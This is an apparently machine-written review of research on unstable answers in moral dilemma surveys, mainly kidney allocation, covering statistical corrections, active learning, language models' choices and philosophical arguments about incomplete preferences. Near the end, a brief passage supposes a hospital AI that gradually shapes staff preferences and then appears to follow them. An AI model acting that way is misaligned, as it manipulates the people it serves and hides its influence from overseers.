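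An opt-out cannot capture every reason why someone finds a single pair hard to judge. Suppose a person wants two kidneys shared evenly between two groups, but slightly prefers the first group. Her answer about one kidney depends on who gets the other. Flanigan and Si show that if she must judge each kidney separately, she may lean towards the first group both times. An algorithm that follows each answer separately would then give that group both kidneys. To avoid this, a survey would have to ask about the overall pattern of decisions.

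### Refusing, skipping and postponing

*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) models responses to a survey about who should receive scarce humanitarian aid. Participants can choose a recipient and, in some scenarios, split the budget or refuse everyone. They can also skip a question and give a reason. The model treats refusing everyone as another option, with a utility that does not depend on who the candidates are. As in the both-bad model, the better any candidate is, the lower the predicted probability of refusal. The model would therefore poorly describe someone who refuses because all the candidates deserve help.

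Nowak excludes skipped questions from the training choices, but the model uses the share of questions a person skipped as information about that person. If people skip the hardest dilemmas, the remaining choices will make them look more decisive than they are, as happened when the coin flips were dropped from the kidney votes. It is too early to say how common this is, because the model has been trained only on an artificial population.

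Economists have tried to separate real indecision from laziness by making it costly to decline to choose. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) reports an experiment in which people faced 75 choices between lotteries and could answer "I'm not choosing now" at a cost. At the end, the researchers drew one of the 75 choices at random and played out the lottery the participant had chosen. Anyone who had put off that choice had to make it then.

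Willingness to pay can also help distinguish indifference from an incomplete preference. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes a proposal by Danan and Ziegelmeyer to treat two options as incomparable if a person will pay a small amount to postpone choosing between them. Someone who considers the options equally good has no reason to pay. The test is harder to interpret in a kidney survey, where a person might pay to avoid feeling responsible for a death.

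Researchers could also ask people why they declined to choose, as McElfresh and colleagues suggested. Dickerson and colleagues wrote more specific opt-outs, including "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information", but tried them only on language models. Answers like these from people would show whether their stated reasons match the models that best fit their choices.

A survey could also ask everyone who flips a coin which patient they would pick if they had to. That would directly measure the 71%, which can now only be estimated by comparing two groups. It would also show whether the people who wanted a coin flip in pair 10 favoured the same patient.

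## What happens when a machine learns from unstable answers, and what helps?

Unstable answers limit how accurately any machine can predict what a person will choose, and they make majorities look smaller than they are. In a large survey, random errors don't turn a majority into a minority, but errors that favor one option can. The best-supported remedy is to ask some questions more than once. Researchers have tested most other remedies only in simulations, or not at all.

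### The accuracy ceiling

If a person picks patient A over patient B 86% of the time, a machine that always predicts A will match her answers 86% of the time. No fixed prediction can do better, however much data the machine has about her.

A machine can easily do worse. If it has seen only one of her answers and copies it, it matches her next answer 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). It would also score 76% if it reproduced her habits perfectly, choosing A at random in 86% of cases. Imitating a person's variability therefore lowers the accuracy score, even though it describes the person better.

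The ceiling on accuracy for a whole survey is the average stability across its questions. This ceiling was about 93% for the six repeated pairs in Boerstler and colleagues' second study, because three of the pairs were easy. An accuracy of 80% would be poor on those pairs but close to the best possible on a set with an average stability of 82%. Few researchers repeat questions, so the ceiling is usually unknown.

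The limit applies only to predictions that stay the same. Someone who picks A for a week and B for the next week has a stability of 50%, but a machine that detected the change could predict nearly all of her answers.

### Prediction errors in the kidney survey

Keswani and colleagues trained three kinds of model on the answers of their 404 participants. Two were small neural networks, fitted separately to each person. One gave each patient a score and used the Bradley-Terry formula to predict the choice from the scores, and the other predicted the choice directly. The team trained both on 80% of a person's answers and tested them on the other 20%. The third was GPT-2, an early language model, which they trained further on half of the pooled answers from all participants.

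The two networks and GPT-2 all predicted unstable people less accurately. With the Bradley-Terry network, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures (responses and models) than for those who were stable on both. With GPT-2 the gap was 5 points, but GPT-2 made more errors than the networks in every group. People who were unstable on just one measure fell in between. With both networks, their error rates were 11 points lower than those of the least stable group.

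The ceiling could explain much of the 16-point gap. Let m be the share of pairs on which a model misses a person's dominant answer, and n her response instability. If the two are independent, the model's error rate is:

error = m(1 − n) + (1 − m)n

If m is 8% in both groups, and instability is 6% in the most stable group and 22% in the least stable one, the error rates are 13% and 26%, a gap of about 13 points. If instability is 8% and 18%, the gap is about 8 points. These rates are invented, but they are plausible because average instability ranged from 6% to 20% across the repeated pairs. The ceiling alone might explain between half and most of the observed gap.

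The same formula helps to explain the smaller gap for GPT-2. A model that often misses the dominant answer will sometimes be right by accident when the person departs from it, so a small gap between groups can be a sign of a poor model. For example, if m is 25%, a 10-point difference in instability produces a gap of only 5 points.

Two other things probably contributed to the 16 points. Unstable answers are harder to learn from, so m is likely to be higher for unstable people. The team had also formed the groups partly by how much models of the same person disagreed, so the least stable group was likely to be hard to predict. A cleaner test would score each model against people's dominant answers to the repeated pairs instead of their single answers.

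Prediction errors also grew with the number of questions since training. The team trained a Bradley-Terry network on each participant's first session and tested it on their later ones. The fitted trend implies that, over the next 240 questions, the error rate rose from about 24% to 31% in the least stable group and from 14% to 17% in the most stable one. Drifting priorities or growing carelessness could explain this rise, but slips at a constant rate can't.

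The size of the trend is uncertain. When the networks learned from the second session instead, errors rose faster in the most stable group than in the least stable one. The team also measured errors over batches of ten questions. Judging by the number of data points, these batches overlapped, so most answers counted several times. This makes the results look more statistically certain than they are.

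### Pooling the answers of many people

A designer who only wants to know what most people prefer can tolerate more instability. Suppose that 70% of people prefer patient A, and that everyone gives the wrong answer 14% of the time. A then gets 0.70 × 0.86 + 0.30 × 0.14, or 64.4% of the votes. In general:

observed share = error + (1 − 2 × error) × true share

| True share preferring A | Observed with 5% error | Observed with 14% error | Observed with 25% error |
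|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 54.5% | 53.6% | 52.5% |
| 70% | 68.0% | 64.4% | 60.0% |
| 90% | 86.0% | 78.8% | 70.0% |

As long as the error rate is below 50%, errors move the observed share toward 50% but never past it. Recruiting more people makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this bias. With 14% error, a survey also needs nearly twice as many respondents to detect the same majority than it would without errors.

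Political scientists have measured this kind of error in conjoint experiments, which ask people to choose between two profiles with randomly drawn features, much like the kidney task. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, repeated eight published studies in surveys of 9,472 respondents. When people saw the same pair again moments later, they made the same choice only about 75% of the time. If everyone errs equally often, that implies an error rate of about 15% per answer, close to the instability on the contested kidney pairs.

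Clayton and colleagues found that correcting for the error often strengthens a result, but can also weaken it or reverse its direction. A comparison can reverse if the error rate differs between questions. For example, suppose 70% of people favour the parent in one pair of patients and 65% do in another. If the error rates are 25% and 5%, the observed shares are 60% and 63.5%, so both pairs still show a majority for the parent, but the second majority looks larger when it is actually smaller. This matters for kidney surveys because people change their answers much more often on some pairs than on others.

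A majority can reverse if one side makes more errors than the other. If 55% of people prefer patient A but pick patient B a fifth of the time, and the other 45% always pick B, A gets only 44% of the votes.

Undecided people can have the same effect in a forced choice. Suppose that of 100 people, 40 prefer A, 35 prefer B and 25 would rather not choose. If 20 of the undecided pick B, perhaps because it is easier to defend, and 5 pick A, B wins by 55 to 45. In McElfresh and colleagues' kidney survey, the option to flip a coin did not change which patient won in any of the 15 pairs. But a designer cannot rule out this effect without letting at least some respondents opt out.

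Some ways of pooling answers also give steadier people more influence. Noothigattu and colleagues averaged the weights fitted to each Moral Machine user, and the Bradley-Terry model gives larger weights to people who answer more reliably. If one steady person's weights favour A by 1.5 and four unsteady people's weights each favour B by 0.3, the average favours A, although four of the five prefer B. Counting each person's model as one vote avoids this problem.

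### Why clever questioning can backfire

An active learning algorithm uses the answers so far to pick the next question, choosing the one whose answer would be most informative. This is often a close call. If the algorithm already predicts that a respondent will pick patient A 95% of the time, her answer will probably add no information.

Suppose a respondent's weights are +0.1 for each year of life gained and +0.5 for each child, so that one child counts as much as five years. To find this exchange rate, the algorithm might begin by setting one child against 20 years, then narrow the range until it reaches one child against six years. She would pick the 20 years 82% of the time but the six years only 52% of the time. Her answers get closer to coin tosses as the algorithm approaches her exchange rate, and if it treats each answer as certain, it may search the wrong range next.

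Keswani and colleagues identify three assumptions behind active learning: preferences are stable and unaffected by question order, the researcher has chosen the right kind of model, and answers contain little noise. They used simulated respondents, who answered up to 50 questions, to test what happens when each assumption fails. They compared random questions with two active methods. One picks the pair closest to the current dividing line between choosing A and choosing B. The other, a Bayesian method, keeps track of many plausible sets of preferences and picks the pair whose answer should narrow them down the most.

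| What went wrong | Bayesian method | Dividing-line method |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences changed, five features | Usually overtook random questions after an early change, within 10 to 20 questions | Recovered more slowly |
| Preferences changed after 20 or 30 questions, ten features | Often no better than random questions, sometimes worse | Often no better, sometimes worse |
| The model was badly wrong about how people decide | About the same as random questions | About the same |
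| Noise was added to each comparison of scores | Better than random questions, even with a lot of noise | Better only with little noise |
| The weights themselves varied from question to question | Better only when the variation was small | Better only when the variation was small |

How much active learning helps depends on the kind of noise. Noise in comparing scores mostly affects close calls, since a small disturbance rarely changes an easy choice. The Bayesian method handled this noise well, and at one of the higher noise levels it was ahead of random questions after as few as 20 comparisons. Noise at that level would change about one in ten answers to random questions, which is within the range seen in the kidney surveys. But if people's weights vary from question to question, active learning helps little.

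A late change of preference did the most damage because the algorithm had chosen its questions based on answers that no longer applied. Random questions do not depend on earlier answers, so the change did not make later ones less useful.

Nobody seems to have run this experiment on people, giving some of them random questions and others questions chosen by an algorithm. The simulated respondents also changed their preferences only once and all at one moment, while real people's preferences may drift. Until someone runs that experiment, mixing random and selected questions would be safer than relying on the algorithm alone.

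### Language models and the coin flip

Language models learn from human writing, and Dickerson and colleagues compared the models' choices about kidney patients with people's. They gave 14 of the pairs from McElfresh and colleagues' first study to nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and put the full set to each model 60 times. In the forced-choice version, 17.3% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% of answers from the models whose figures the team lists.

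That comparison mixes disagreement between people with instability in one person's answers. A model that gives the same answer 97% of the time differs from a population but behaves much like a single person facing a fairly easy pair. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would consult one model repeatedly, so its answers should reflect the range of human opinion. Whether they should depends on the model's purpose. A model meant to represent the public would hide real disagreement if it always gave the same answer, but one that assists a particular doctor need not reproduce other people's views.

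The models also rarely chose to flip a coin when given the option, whereas people had done so in about 30% of their answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the coin more often than the other models, but still much less often than people did. Replacing the coin flip with an answer such as "Neither patient deserves the kidney" made little difference for most models. In a separate test on the pairs from Boerstler and colleagues' surveys, the models agreed with people on the clear cases but often favoured the less popular patient in the contested ones. A designer who replaced a survey with such a model would therefore get the least reliable results on contested cases, where a survey is most needed.

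Training on human answers helped. The team trained four smaller models on each person's first 30 answers, 3,960 in all, and tested them on the last ten, as it did with its small neural network. The table shows the percentage each model got right.

| Model | Forced choice: before training | After | Coin flip allowed: before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 54.3 | 69.3 | 40.9 | 57.4 |
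| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.9 | 73.6 | 45.9 | 59.4 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 58.0 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 65.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.1 | 72.1 | 41.4 | 56.4 |
| Small neural network | – | 76.6 | – | 66.6 |
| Decision tree | – | 77.6 | – | 64.4 |

The best language model only matched the two simple methods in the last rows, which learned only from the same answers. After training, the language models did choose coin flips, but more than 60% of these were in cases where the person had picked a patient, and the models missed more than 75% of the coin flips that people made. If people flip a coin 30% of the time, a model that chose coin flips at random would be wrong on 70% of them, so the models may have learned how often people decline to choose without learning much about when.

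Part of this failure was unavoidable because the models learned from everyone's answers together and had no information about whose answer they were predicting. If half of the respondents flip a coin for a given pair and half pick a patient, no such model can predict all of their answers correctly. A suitable method does predict better with personal information. In another test, a small neural network fitted to 20 of one person's forced choices predicted that person's other 20 with 82.4% accuracy. Showing large language models the same 20 examples barely helped, with GPT-4o's accuracy falling from 60.5% to 57.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rising from 58.5% to 64.2%.

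No published study seems to have offered the coin flip to the strongest models of late 2026. The closest recent test is in *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026), which asked models to predict people's recorded decisions, then either act on the prediction or hand the case to a human. On dilemmas from the Moral Machine, six openly available models handed over between 68% and 100% of cases. Models that seldom flip a coin may therefore be willing to let a person decide. But a model that hands over nearly every case is no better at telling hard cases from easy ones than a model that never does.

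DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also derive a rule that a machine should ask when its chance of being right is below 1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error). If an error costs four times as much as asking, the threshold is 75%. Most models acted on a wrong estimate of their own accuracy. Across four everyday tasks, such as predicting hotel cancellations, the models' average accuracy was between 75% and 80%, but they behaved as if it were from 76% to 97%.

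Unstable answers complicate this rule because it treats the human's decision as correct. If a person's stability is 86%, even a perfect model of her is right at most 86% of the time, so under the rule it would ask her whenever an error is more than about seven times as bad as asking. But she would also depart from her usual answer 14% of the time when asked, so asking her once more doesn't make the machine any more likely to get her usual answer.

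### Remedies that depend on the survey

Repeating questions has the best evidence behind it, because it measures the problem directly. King (2025), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, a lecture on the political science work, advises researchers to add a single repeated question. If everyone errs equally often and independently, the share of people who give the same answer twice reveals the error rate:

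error = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

With 75% agreement, the error is 14.6%. The researcher can then recover the true share by subtracting the error from the observed share and dividing the result by 1 − 2 × error.

A researcher running a kidney survey would need to repeat several pairs of different difficulty and correct each kind separately, because the error rate depends heavily on the question. If she measured a 14% error rate on a contested pair and used it to correct a clear pair that 99% of respondents answered the same way, the corrected share would be an impossible 118%.

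Repeating a question can also give a machine more accurate data about one person. If she picks her dominant answer 86% of the time, the majority of three answers will be the dominant one 95% of the time, and the majority of five 98% of the time. If she picks it only 60% of the time, these figures fall to 65% and 68%. A few repetitions therefore work well for occasional slips, but someone whose answers are almost evenly split would have to answer the same question dozens of times.

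Opt-outs address a different problem, since they keep people who don't want to choose from adding arbitrary votes. Simulations by Flanigan and Si suggest that they also help an algorithm learn people's weights faster. But no study seems to have compared how stable people's answers are with and without an opt-out. Some of the instability might remain, with people switching between a patient and the coin flip instead of between two patients.

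Confidence ratings could show which answers are close calls, so that a designer could give them less weight or ask about those pairs again. Keswani and colleagues had to infer how hard each pair was from the fitted scores, which don't distinguish difficulty from carelessness. A rating would be more direct, but no study of machine dilemmas seems to have tested whether it predicts which answers people will change. A person could also feel sure each time and still give different answers to the same dilemma.

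Asking people for their reasons could help explain why their answers changed. Keswani and colleagues argue that choices alone cannot show this, even when researchers collect them over several sessions. If a respondent later says she had not considered how long a child needs a parent, she has probably changed her mind. If she gives the same reason for opposite choices, a slip is more likely. But explaining a choice can itself change a person's view, as it may have done in the kidney interviews. It would therefore make sense to wait until a person has changed her answer before asking for reasons, and to ask some people whose answers stayed the same for comparison.

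### Remedies in the training

Designers can also keep the same survey and change how the machine learns from it. Keswani and colleagues point to two methods that other researchers developed for language models. Noise-robust training allows for errors in the recorded answers, while recency weighting gives later answers more influence. Keswani and colleagues did not try either method on their kidney data.

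Noise-robust training suits a respondent whose priorities are fixed but who sometimes slips. Her early answers are as good as her later ones, so recency weighting wastes information. Recency weighting suits a respondent whose priorities have changed, because noise-robust training may treat her new answers as errors. If a respondent has instead become tired or bored, recency weighting gives the most influence to her worst answers.

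Giving recent answers more weight would probably help little over a period as short as the kidney survey. Errors grew by about 7 percentage points in the least stable group and 3 in the most stable over the 240 questions after the first session. A perfect correction for drift could remove at most that increase, and the weighting would make the machine rely on fewer answers, which raises its error rate. The balance could be quite different over several years, but no data cover that long a period.

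A designer could compare how often people change their answers when a pair is repeated within a session and when it is repeated on a different day, to help choose between these methods. If people change their answers more often between days, the designer has a reason to collect new answers periodically and give those more weight.

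## Do unstable answers show that there is no fixed preference to find?

Unstable answers do not by themselves show that a person has no fixed preference, because someone with a settled view can answer differently by mistake. Someone without a settled view can also give the same answer every time out of habit. At least four explanations fit the changed answers in the kidney surveys, and the right one probably differs from person to person. A designer needs to know which explanation applies in order to decide whether to use a person's first answer, her latest, an average or only one that she stands by after reflection.

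### The argument from instability

The argument has two premises:

1. If a person has a fixed preference between two options, she gives the same answer whenever nothing relevant has changed.
2. In hard cases, people give different answers although nothing relevant has changed.

People therefore have no fixed preference in those cases. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong make a similar argument about values. They reason that if stable values such as honesty guided moral judgments, people would at least judge an identical case the same way a few days later.

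A person with a fixed preference can still give different answers if they misread a number or give one fact too much weight, especially when the options are close. The first premise sounds plausible partly because people expect moral views to be steady, but that is an expectation about how people ought to answer. Someone who condemns the death penalty on Monday and defends it on Tuesday for no reason seems inconsistent, while nobody criticises a diner for ordering pasta one day and pizza the next.

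A more defensible premise is that someone with a fixed preference gives the same answer most of the time. The argument then applies to far fewer people, since only a few participants in the second study by Boerstler and colleagues split their answers close to evenly on any contested pair.

The second premise depends on what counts as relevant. The facts on the screen stay the same, but a respondent may fill in missing details differently on another day, or think of a reason she had missed. Her answer then changes because something relevant to her has changed. Other influences are plainly irrelevant. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong mention tiredness, drink and a smelly bin near the computer as possible causes of unstable judgments, though they did not test them. A change of answer caused by one of these would not show that she lacks a preference, since a bad mood can override a preference she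 still has.

Another reply is that the changed answers are only measurement error. If so, they don't show that people lack fixed preferences, but they do mean that a single survey can't reliably identify each person's preferences.

People's answers about clear pairs of patients are almost perfectly stable, which rules out the conclusion that they have no preferences about who should get a kidney. But these answers reveal little about how people trade one feature against another. If patient A would gain more years of life, has more children and has waited longer, A wins under any weights that count those features in A's favour. A respondent could switch between such weights every day and still always choose A. The clear cases therefore show that people consistently count the same facts in a patient's favour, but not that they consistently give each fact the same weight, and the hard cases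 depend on those weights.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also draw a conclusion that holds whether or not a preference exists. If a person makes two incompatible judgments about the same act, at least one is mistaken, and if she has no independent way to tell which, she has little reason to trust either. They compare this to a disagreement between two equally competent people. The comparison works best for someone who is evenly split. Someone who gives one answer nine times out of ten is more like nine people who disagree with a tenth, although her nine answers may all share the same mistake.

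### Four explanations and what they predict

Each explanation predicts a different pattern in the answers:

| Explanation | What the person has | What researchers should find |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | A complete, fixed ranking and occasional errors | Errors mostly on close calls, with no trend over time |
| Constructed preferences | No ranking of the options until she has to answer | Answers that depend on the format and settle with practice |
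| Incomplete preferences | A ranking with gaps | A wish to opt out that survives a small improvement to one option |
| A changed mind | One ranking at first and another later | A lasting shift that she endorses |

Noise explains why people are least stable when they find the options nearly equal, but not why models of the same person agreed slightly less as the time between sessions grew, unless people also became more careless.

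The sacrificial dilemmas allow a sharper test because people judged them three times. Suppose a respondent picks A with the same probability, p, every time. The probability that she switches and then switches back (A, B, A or B, A, B) is p(1 − p). The probability that she switches and keeps her new answer (A, B, B or B, A, A) is also p(1 − p). So if noise is the only cause of switching, people should undo half of their switches the next time they answer, whatever p is. If they have changed their minds, they should undo very few.

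Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that when a verdict had reversed between the first and second rounds, its odds of reversing between the second and third were about five times those of a verdict that had not. They concluded that the changes generally did not last. But given how often people reversed their verdicts overall, these odds imply that people undid only about a third of their first reversals. If the reversals were only noise, people would have undone nearly half, allowing for some moves to the "Neither" option. The changes therefore lasted somewhat longer than noise would explain, perhaps because some people really changed their minds, or because they remembered their latest answer and repeated it.

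People's own reports give little support to the idea that most of them changed their minds. After the third round, 46.5% said they had thought about or discussed the dilemmas outside the study, and 16.2% said they had changed their mind about at least one as a result. This latter group accounted for about 19% of the reversals, so they reversed their verdicts only slightly more often than everyone else. Open-minded people were no more likely than others to reverse a verdict, and two measures of how much people like to think and reflect were only weakly related to reversals, in opposite directions. But the self-reports are not decisive, because people are often wrong about why they decide as they do.

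*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) defends the view that people construct their preferences, and suggests modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by several separate standards, then weighs those evaluations against one another where she can, and then chooses. The weighing depends on the context, so the same person can reach different rankings without changing her standards. The effects of order and wording fit this account.

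The evidence that answers settle with practice is mixed. The sacrificial judgments were a little steadier between the last two rounds than between the first two. In the larger kidney survey, nearly half of the participants relied more and more on their most important feature, but the others, whose answers were less stable, kept using many features to the end. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people may not have formed their preferences yet. That is possible, but if settled and unsettled answers both count as signs that people construct their preferences, no result could count against that idea. To test it, researchers would have to specify in advance how much practice should be enough for answers to settle.

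Several explanations can be true of the same person. She may have no ranking of two patients, construct one because the survey forces her to choose, and then misclick.

### Why a small improvement matters

Forced choices alone cannot easily distinguish noise from an incomplete preference. Someone who finds two patients almost equal and someone who cannot rank them may both pick each patient about half the time. An argument from philosophy suggests a way to tell these two cases apart.

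Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls it the small-improvement argument. Imagine a career as a corporate lawyer and one as a philosopher, with the details filled in so that neither seems better than the other. Now add $1,000 to the lawyer's salary. The argument runs as follows:

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the philosophical one.
2. The legal career with the extra $1,000 is better than the original legal career.
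3. The legal career with the extra $1,000 is not better than the philosophical one.
4. So the two original careers were not equally good either.

The last step works because improving one of two exactly equal options should make it the better one, just as adding a gram to one side of a balanced scale tips it. Ronald de Sousa introduced the argument in 1974. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who later worked on the kidney studies, applied it to conflicts between moral requirements.

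Critics reply that we may simply not know which career is better. Chang answers with an example about taste. A person tries a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and judges that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better to her than the first tea, but still not better than the coffee. She is the authority on what tastes better to her, so it is hard to see what she could be ignorant of.

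A question about who should get a kidney is less like a question about taste. A respondent may believe that one patient has the stronger claim without being able to tell which. Chang argues that ignorance does not explain every such case either. She imagines a hiring committee that studies two philosophers' work closely and concludes that neither has shown more talent. The committee has positive evidence for that judgment, so it is not merely failing to find a difference. A survey respondent who spends ten seconds on each pair has much weaker grounds for such a judgment, so ignorance remains a serious possibility in her case.

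Chang also gives a version that does not rely on judgments about particular careers. Suppose that a one-dollar raise can never turn a career from worse to better than a very different one. If the two careers were equal at some salary, 50 cents more would make the first one better and 50 cents less would make it worse. A one-dollar raise would then turn it from worse to better, which contradicts the supposition. So at some salary the first career is neither better, worse nor equal. This resembles the old puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, and Chang accepts that she must show that her argument does not depend on vague words in the same way.

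Most philosophers who accept the small-improvement argument conclude that the two options are incomparable. Chang disagrees because she thinks there may be more ways for two things to compare than "better", "worse" and "equally good". She calls a fourth relation parity, and describes options related in this way as "on a par".

To show that some of these options are still comparable, she asks us to compare the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She then has us imagine a series of sculptors from Michelangelo to a very bad one, each slightly worse than the last in one respect. Mozart is clearly comparable with the bad sculptor. If such a small difference can't make two things incomparable, we can work back along the series and conclude that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too. Elson (2014) objects in *Heaps and Chains* that this argument exploits the vagueness of "is comparable with".

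The dispute matters more for justifying a choice than for measuring preferences. Chang believes that a choice between two options can be justified only if they are comparable, so on her view a choice could be justified if the options are on a par, but not if they are incomparable. A single utility score can't represent either relation, because one number must be higher than, lower than or equal to another.

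Researchers could turn the argument into a survey. Suppose a respondent splits her choices evenly between two very different patients, and one extra year of life adds 0.1 to a patient's score. The researchers then give patient A extra years of life and repeat the question many times. The second column shows the percentages from the Bradley-Terry model if her scores for the two patients were equal before the improvement and her answers are noisy. The third column assumes that she cannot rank the patients unless the improvement exceeds 10 years, and picks at random when she can't.

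| Extra years for patient A | Chooses A: equal scores and noise | Chooses A: a gap in the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 55% | 50% |
| 5 | 62% | 50% |
| 20 | 88% | Almost 100% |

The two patterns are easy to tell apart at five and 20 years, but not at two. Neither kidney team ran such a test. The test would also fail with people who fill gaps in their rankings by following a habit, such as always favouring whoever has waited longer. An opt-out would help, because someone with a gap in her ranking should often use it both before and after the five-year improvement.

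### Patients who differ by one drink

McElfresh and colleagues describe a simpler case. Two patients who could receive a kidney are identical except that patient A has three drinks a week and patient B has four. In their studies, people overwhelmingly gave the kidney to A when they had to choose, but most preferred to flip a coin when that was an option.

McElfresh and colleagues do not report numbers for this pair. The pattern matches pair 10 in their first study, where most people wanted a coin flip but nearly everyone who had to choose picked the same patient. They do not say whether pair 10 was the one-drink pair.

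People who flipped the coin cannot all have thought the patients exactly equal. If they had, those who had to choose would have split about evenly, but they did not. Two other explanations fit this result better.

The first is an incomplete preference. If the two patients drank the same amount, their descriptions would be identical, and a coin flip would be an obvious way to choose between them. Having one fewer drink a week is a small improvement for patient A, but most people still want to flip a coin. When they must pick a patient, nearly all of them decide by the difference in drinking, because it is the only one they can see.

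This explanation needs an extra assumption, however. In Chang's examples, each option is better in some respects and worse in others. Here patient A is at least as good as the other patient on every fact in the description, so no conflict between features could leave a gap in the ranking. The gap would have to come from the patients being different people. A respondent might think that two people's claims to life cannot be ranked so finely that a difference of one drink would decide between them.

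The second explanation is a fairness threshold. A respondent ranks patient A slightly higher but thinks that a difference below some threshold should not decide who lives, so she wants both patients to have the same chance. Her preferences are then complete, because she prefers a coin flip over giving the kidney to A, and prefers giving it to A over giving it to B.

A study of choices between infants in intensive care supports the idea of a threshold. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, report that participants favoured the infant who would live much longer, but tended to prefer a coin toss when the difference was small, such as 40 years of life against 41. Only two of 109 participants wanted to toss a coin when the choice was between saving one life and saving five.

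These results do not rule out incomplete preferences, because even someone whose ranking has gaps would prefer one option if it were improved enough. Both explanations predict that people will flip a coin for one drink, choose A when there is no coin, and choose A directly when the difference is large.

Researchers could distinguish a fairness threshold from an incomplete preference by asking which patient has the stronger claim before asking what the hospital should do. Someone with a fairness threshold would say that A's claim is slightly stronger and still want a coin flip. Someone with an incomplete preference would say that neither claim is stronger, and that they are not equal either. Researchers could also offer to let the transplant team decide instead of flipping a coin. A person who wants equal chances should object, since the team might pick A. A person with an incomplete preference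 has no special reason to insist on a coin, and neither does someone who only wants to avoid responsibility, which McElfresh and colleagues consider another likely motive.

Whichever explanation is right, a machine trained on forced choices would learn to give the kidney to A every time, although most people wanted B to have an even chance. McElfresh and colleagues suggest that forcing a choice could therefore bias the results against patients who drink more than average.

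### Which answer should count?

Suppose a respondent chooses one patient one day and the other patient on another day, and a designer wants to respect her view. Keswani and colleagues argue that which answer the designer should use depends on why her answer changed. They distinguish legitimate changes, such as adopting a new value after reflection, from arbitrary ones, such as a slip caused by tiredness. The distinction is sensible but hard to apply without knowing her reasons.

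One option is to count her first answer. She gave it before she grew tired or bored, and before other questions could influence her. If people later simplify their decisions to save effort, their early answers may better reflect a judgment based on all the facts. But a first answer may also come from someone who has never thought about kidney allocation and has no settled view yet. And if noise explains the change, there is no reason to think the first answer is more accurate than the second.

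Treating a person's latest answer as their preference allows them to learn and change their mind. Keswani and colleagues imagine someone who supports one policy for allocating medical resources and later revises it to be more equitable. A machine that kept applying the old policy would act on a view the person had rejected. But the latest answer may only reflect fatigue, or a change the person would not welcome. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people's preferences can adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings.

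The machine itself might also have changed the person's preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that if we judge an AI system only by whether it satisfies the preferences people express, we cannot tell a system that respects people's choices from one that has shaped what they want. For example, a hospital program that always favored younger patients might gradually persuade the staff to do the same. If it then learned from the staff's latest answers, it would appear to be following their views.

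An average uses all of the answers, and is the best choice if she has a fixed preference and makes random errors. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest that passing influences may largely cancel out across several judgments. But if her priorities have really changed, an average can produce a policy that she never held. Suppose that she cares only about years of life gained on Monday and only about waiting time on Thursday, and that three patients have these scores out of 10:

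| Patient | Monday's score | Thursday's score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: would gain many years, has just joined the list | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Y: would gain few years, has waited longest | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Z: fairly good on both | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A person may choose X on Monday and Y on Thursday, while the average of her answers favours Z. Z may be a reasonable compromise, but she did not propose it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more generally that averaging treats a person as a series of separate selves, and somebody must decide how much weight her past, present and future selves should have. Averaging also ignores that she is one person, who may want to be guided by what she thinks now.

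The remaining option is to count the answer she endorses on reflection. A researcher could show her both answers, give her time and any missing facts, and ask which one she stands by. Keswani and colleagues suggest something similar for people who weigh many features in every case. A machine could use their current preferences but point out where they had answered the same question differently. For people who have not yet formed a preference, the team suggests presenting more cases and waiting.

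This approach has the best chance of separating slips from real changes, but reflection does not guarantee a stable answer. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that telling people to stop and consider both sides did not reduce the effect of question order. Reflection can also create a view that was not there before. Researchers also cannot treat slow answers as more considered, because slower answers in the kidney surveys tended to be less stable.

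Changes in a person's values pose a deeper problem. Designers sometimes try to predict what she would want if she knew more or thought harder. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution because it works when she has learned a fact or corrected a mistake. But someone who becomes a parent may start to give more weight to patients with children without having been mistaken before. If neither view is better informed, predicting what she would want with more information does not settle which one to use.

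She may also decide on reflection that she cannot rank the patients. A researcher who then insists on an answer would create a preference and record it as one she already had. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good AI assistant should admit that some choices are hard, help the person understand them and leave the decision to her. A hospital still has to give somebody the kidney, but it can adopt a lottery or another fair procedure for such cases.

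### Can noisy answers still inform policy?

Some philosophers would ignore surveys about machine dilemmas. John Harris called the Moral Machine experiment "useless". Savulescu and colleagues disagree, although they also reject the idea that machines should simply do what most people want.

They give three main reasons for listening to the public. Ethical theories disagree with one another, so policymakers can't use the advice to follow the correct one. The theories also rest partly on philosophers' intuitions, which irrelevant influences can also sway. In a democracy, public support counts in favour of a policy, even if it is not decisive.

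Their proposal adapts reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls. A person who uses it compares her judgments about particular cases with her general principles, and revises either until they fit together. In the collective version, researchers collect the public's judgments and policymakers compare them with several ethical theories. The procedure has three steps:

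1. Researchers screen out answers that depend on wording, order or a passing mood, and check that the sample represents the public.
2. Policymakers and other deliberators ask which of the remaining judgments fit with serious ethical theories.
3. They recommend a policy, giving most weight to public opinion where the theories reasonably disagree.

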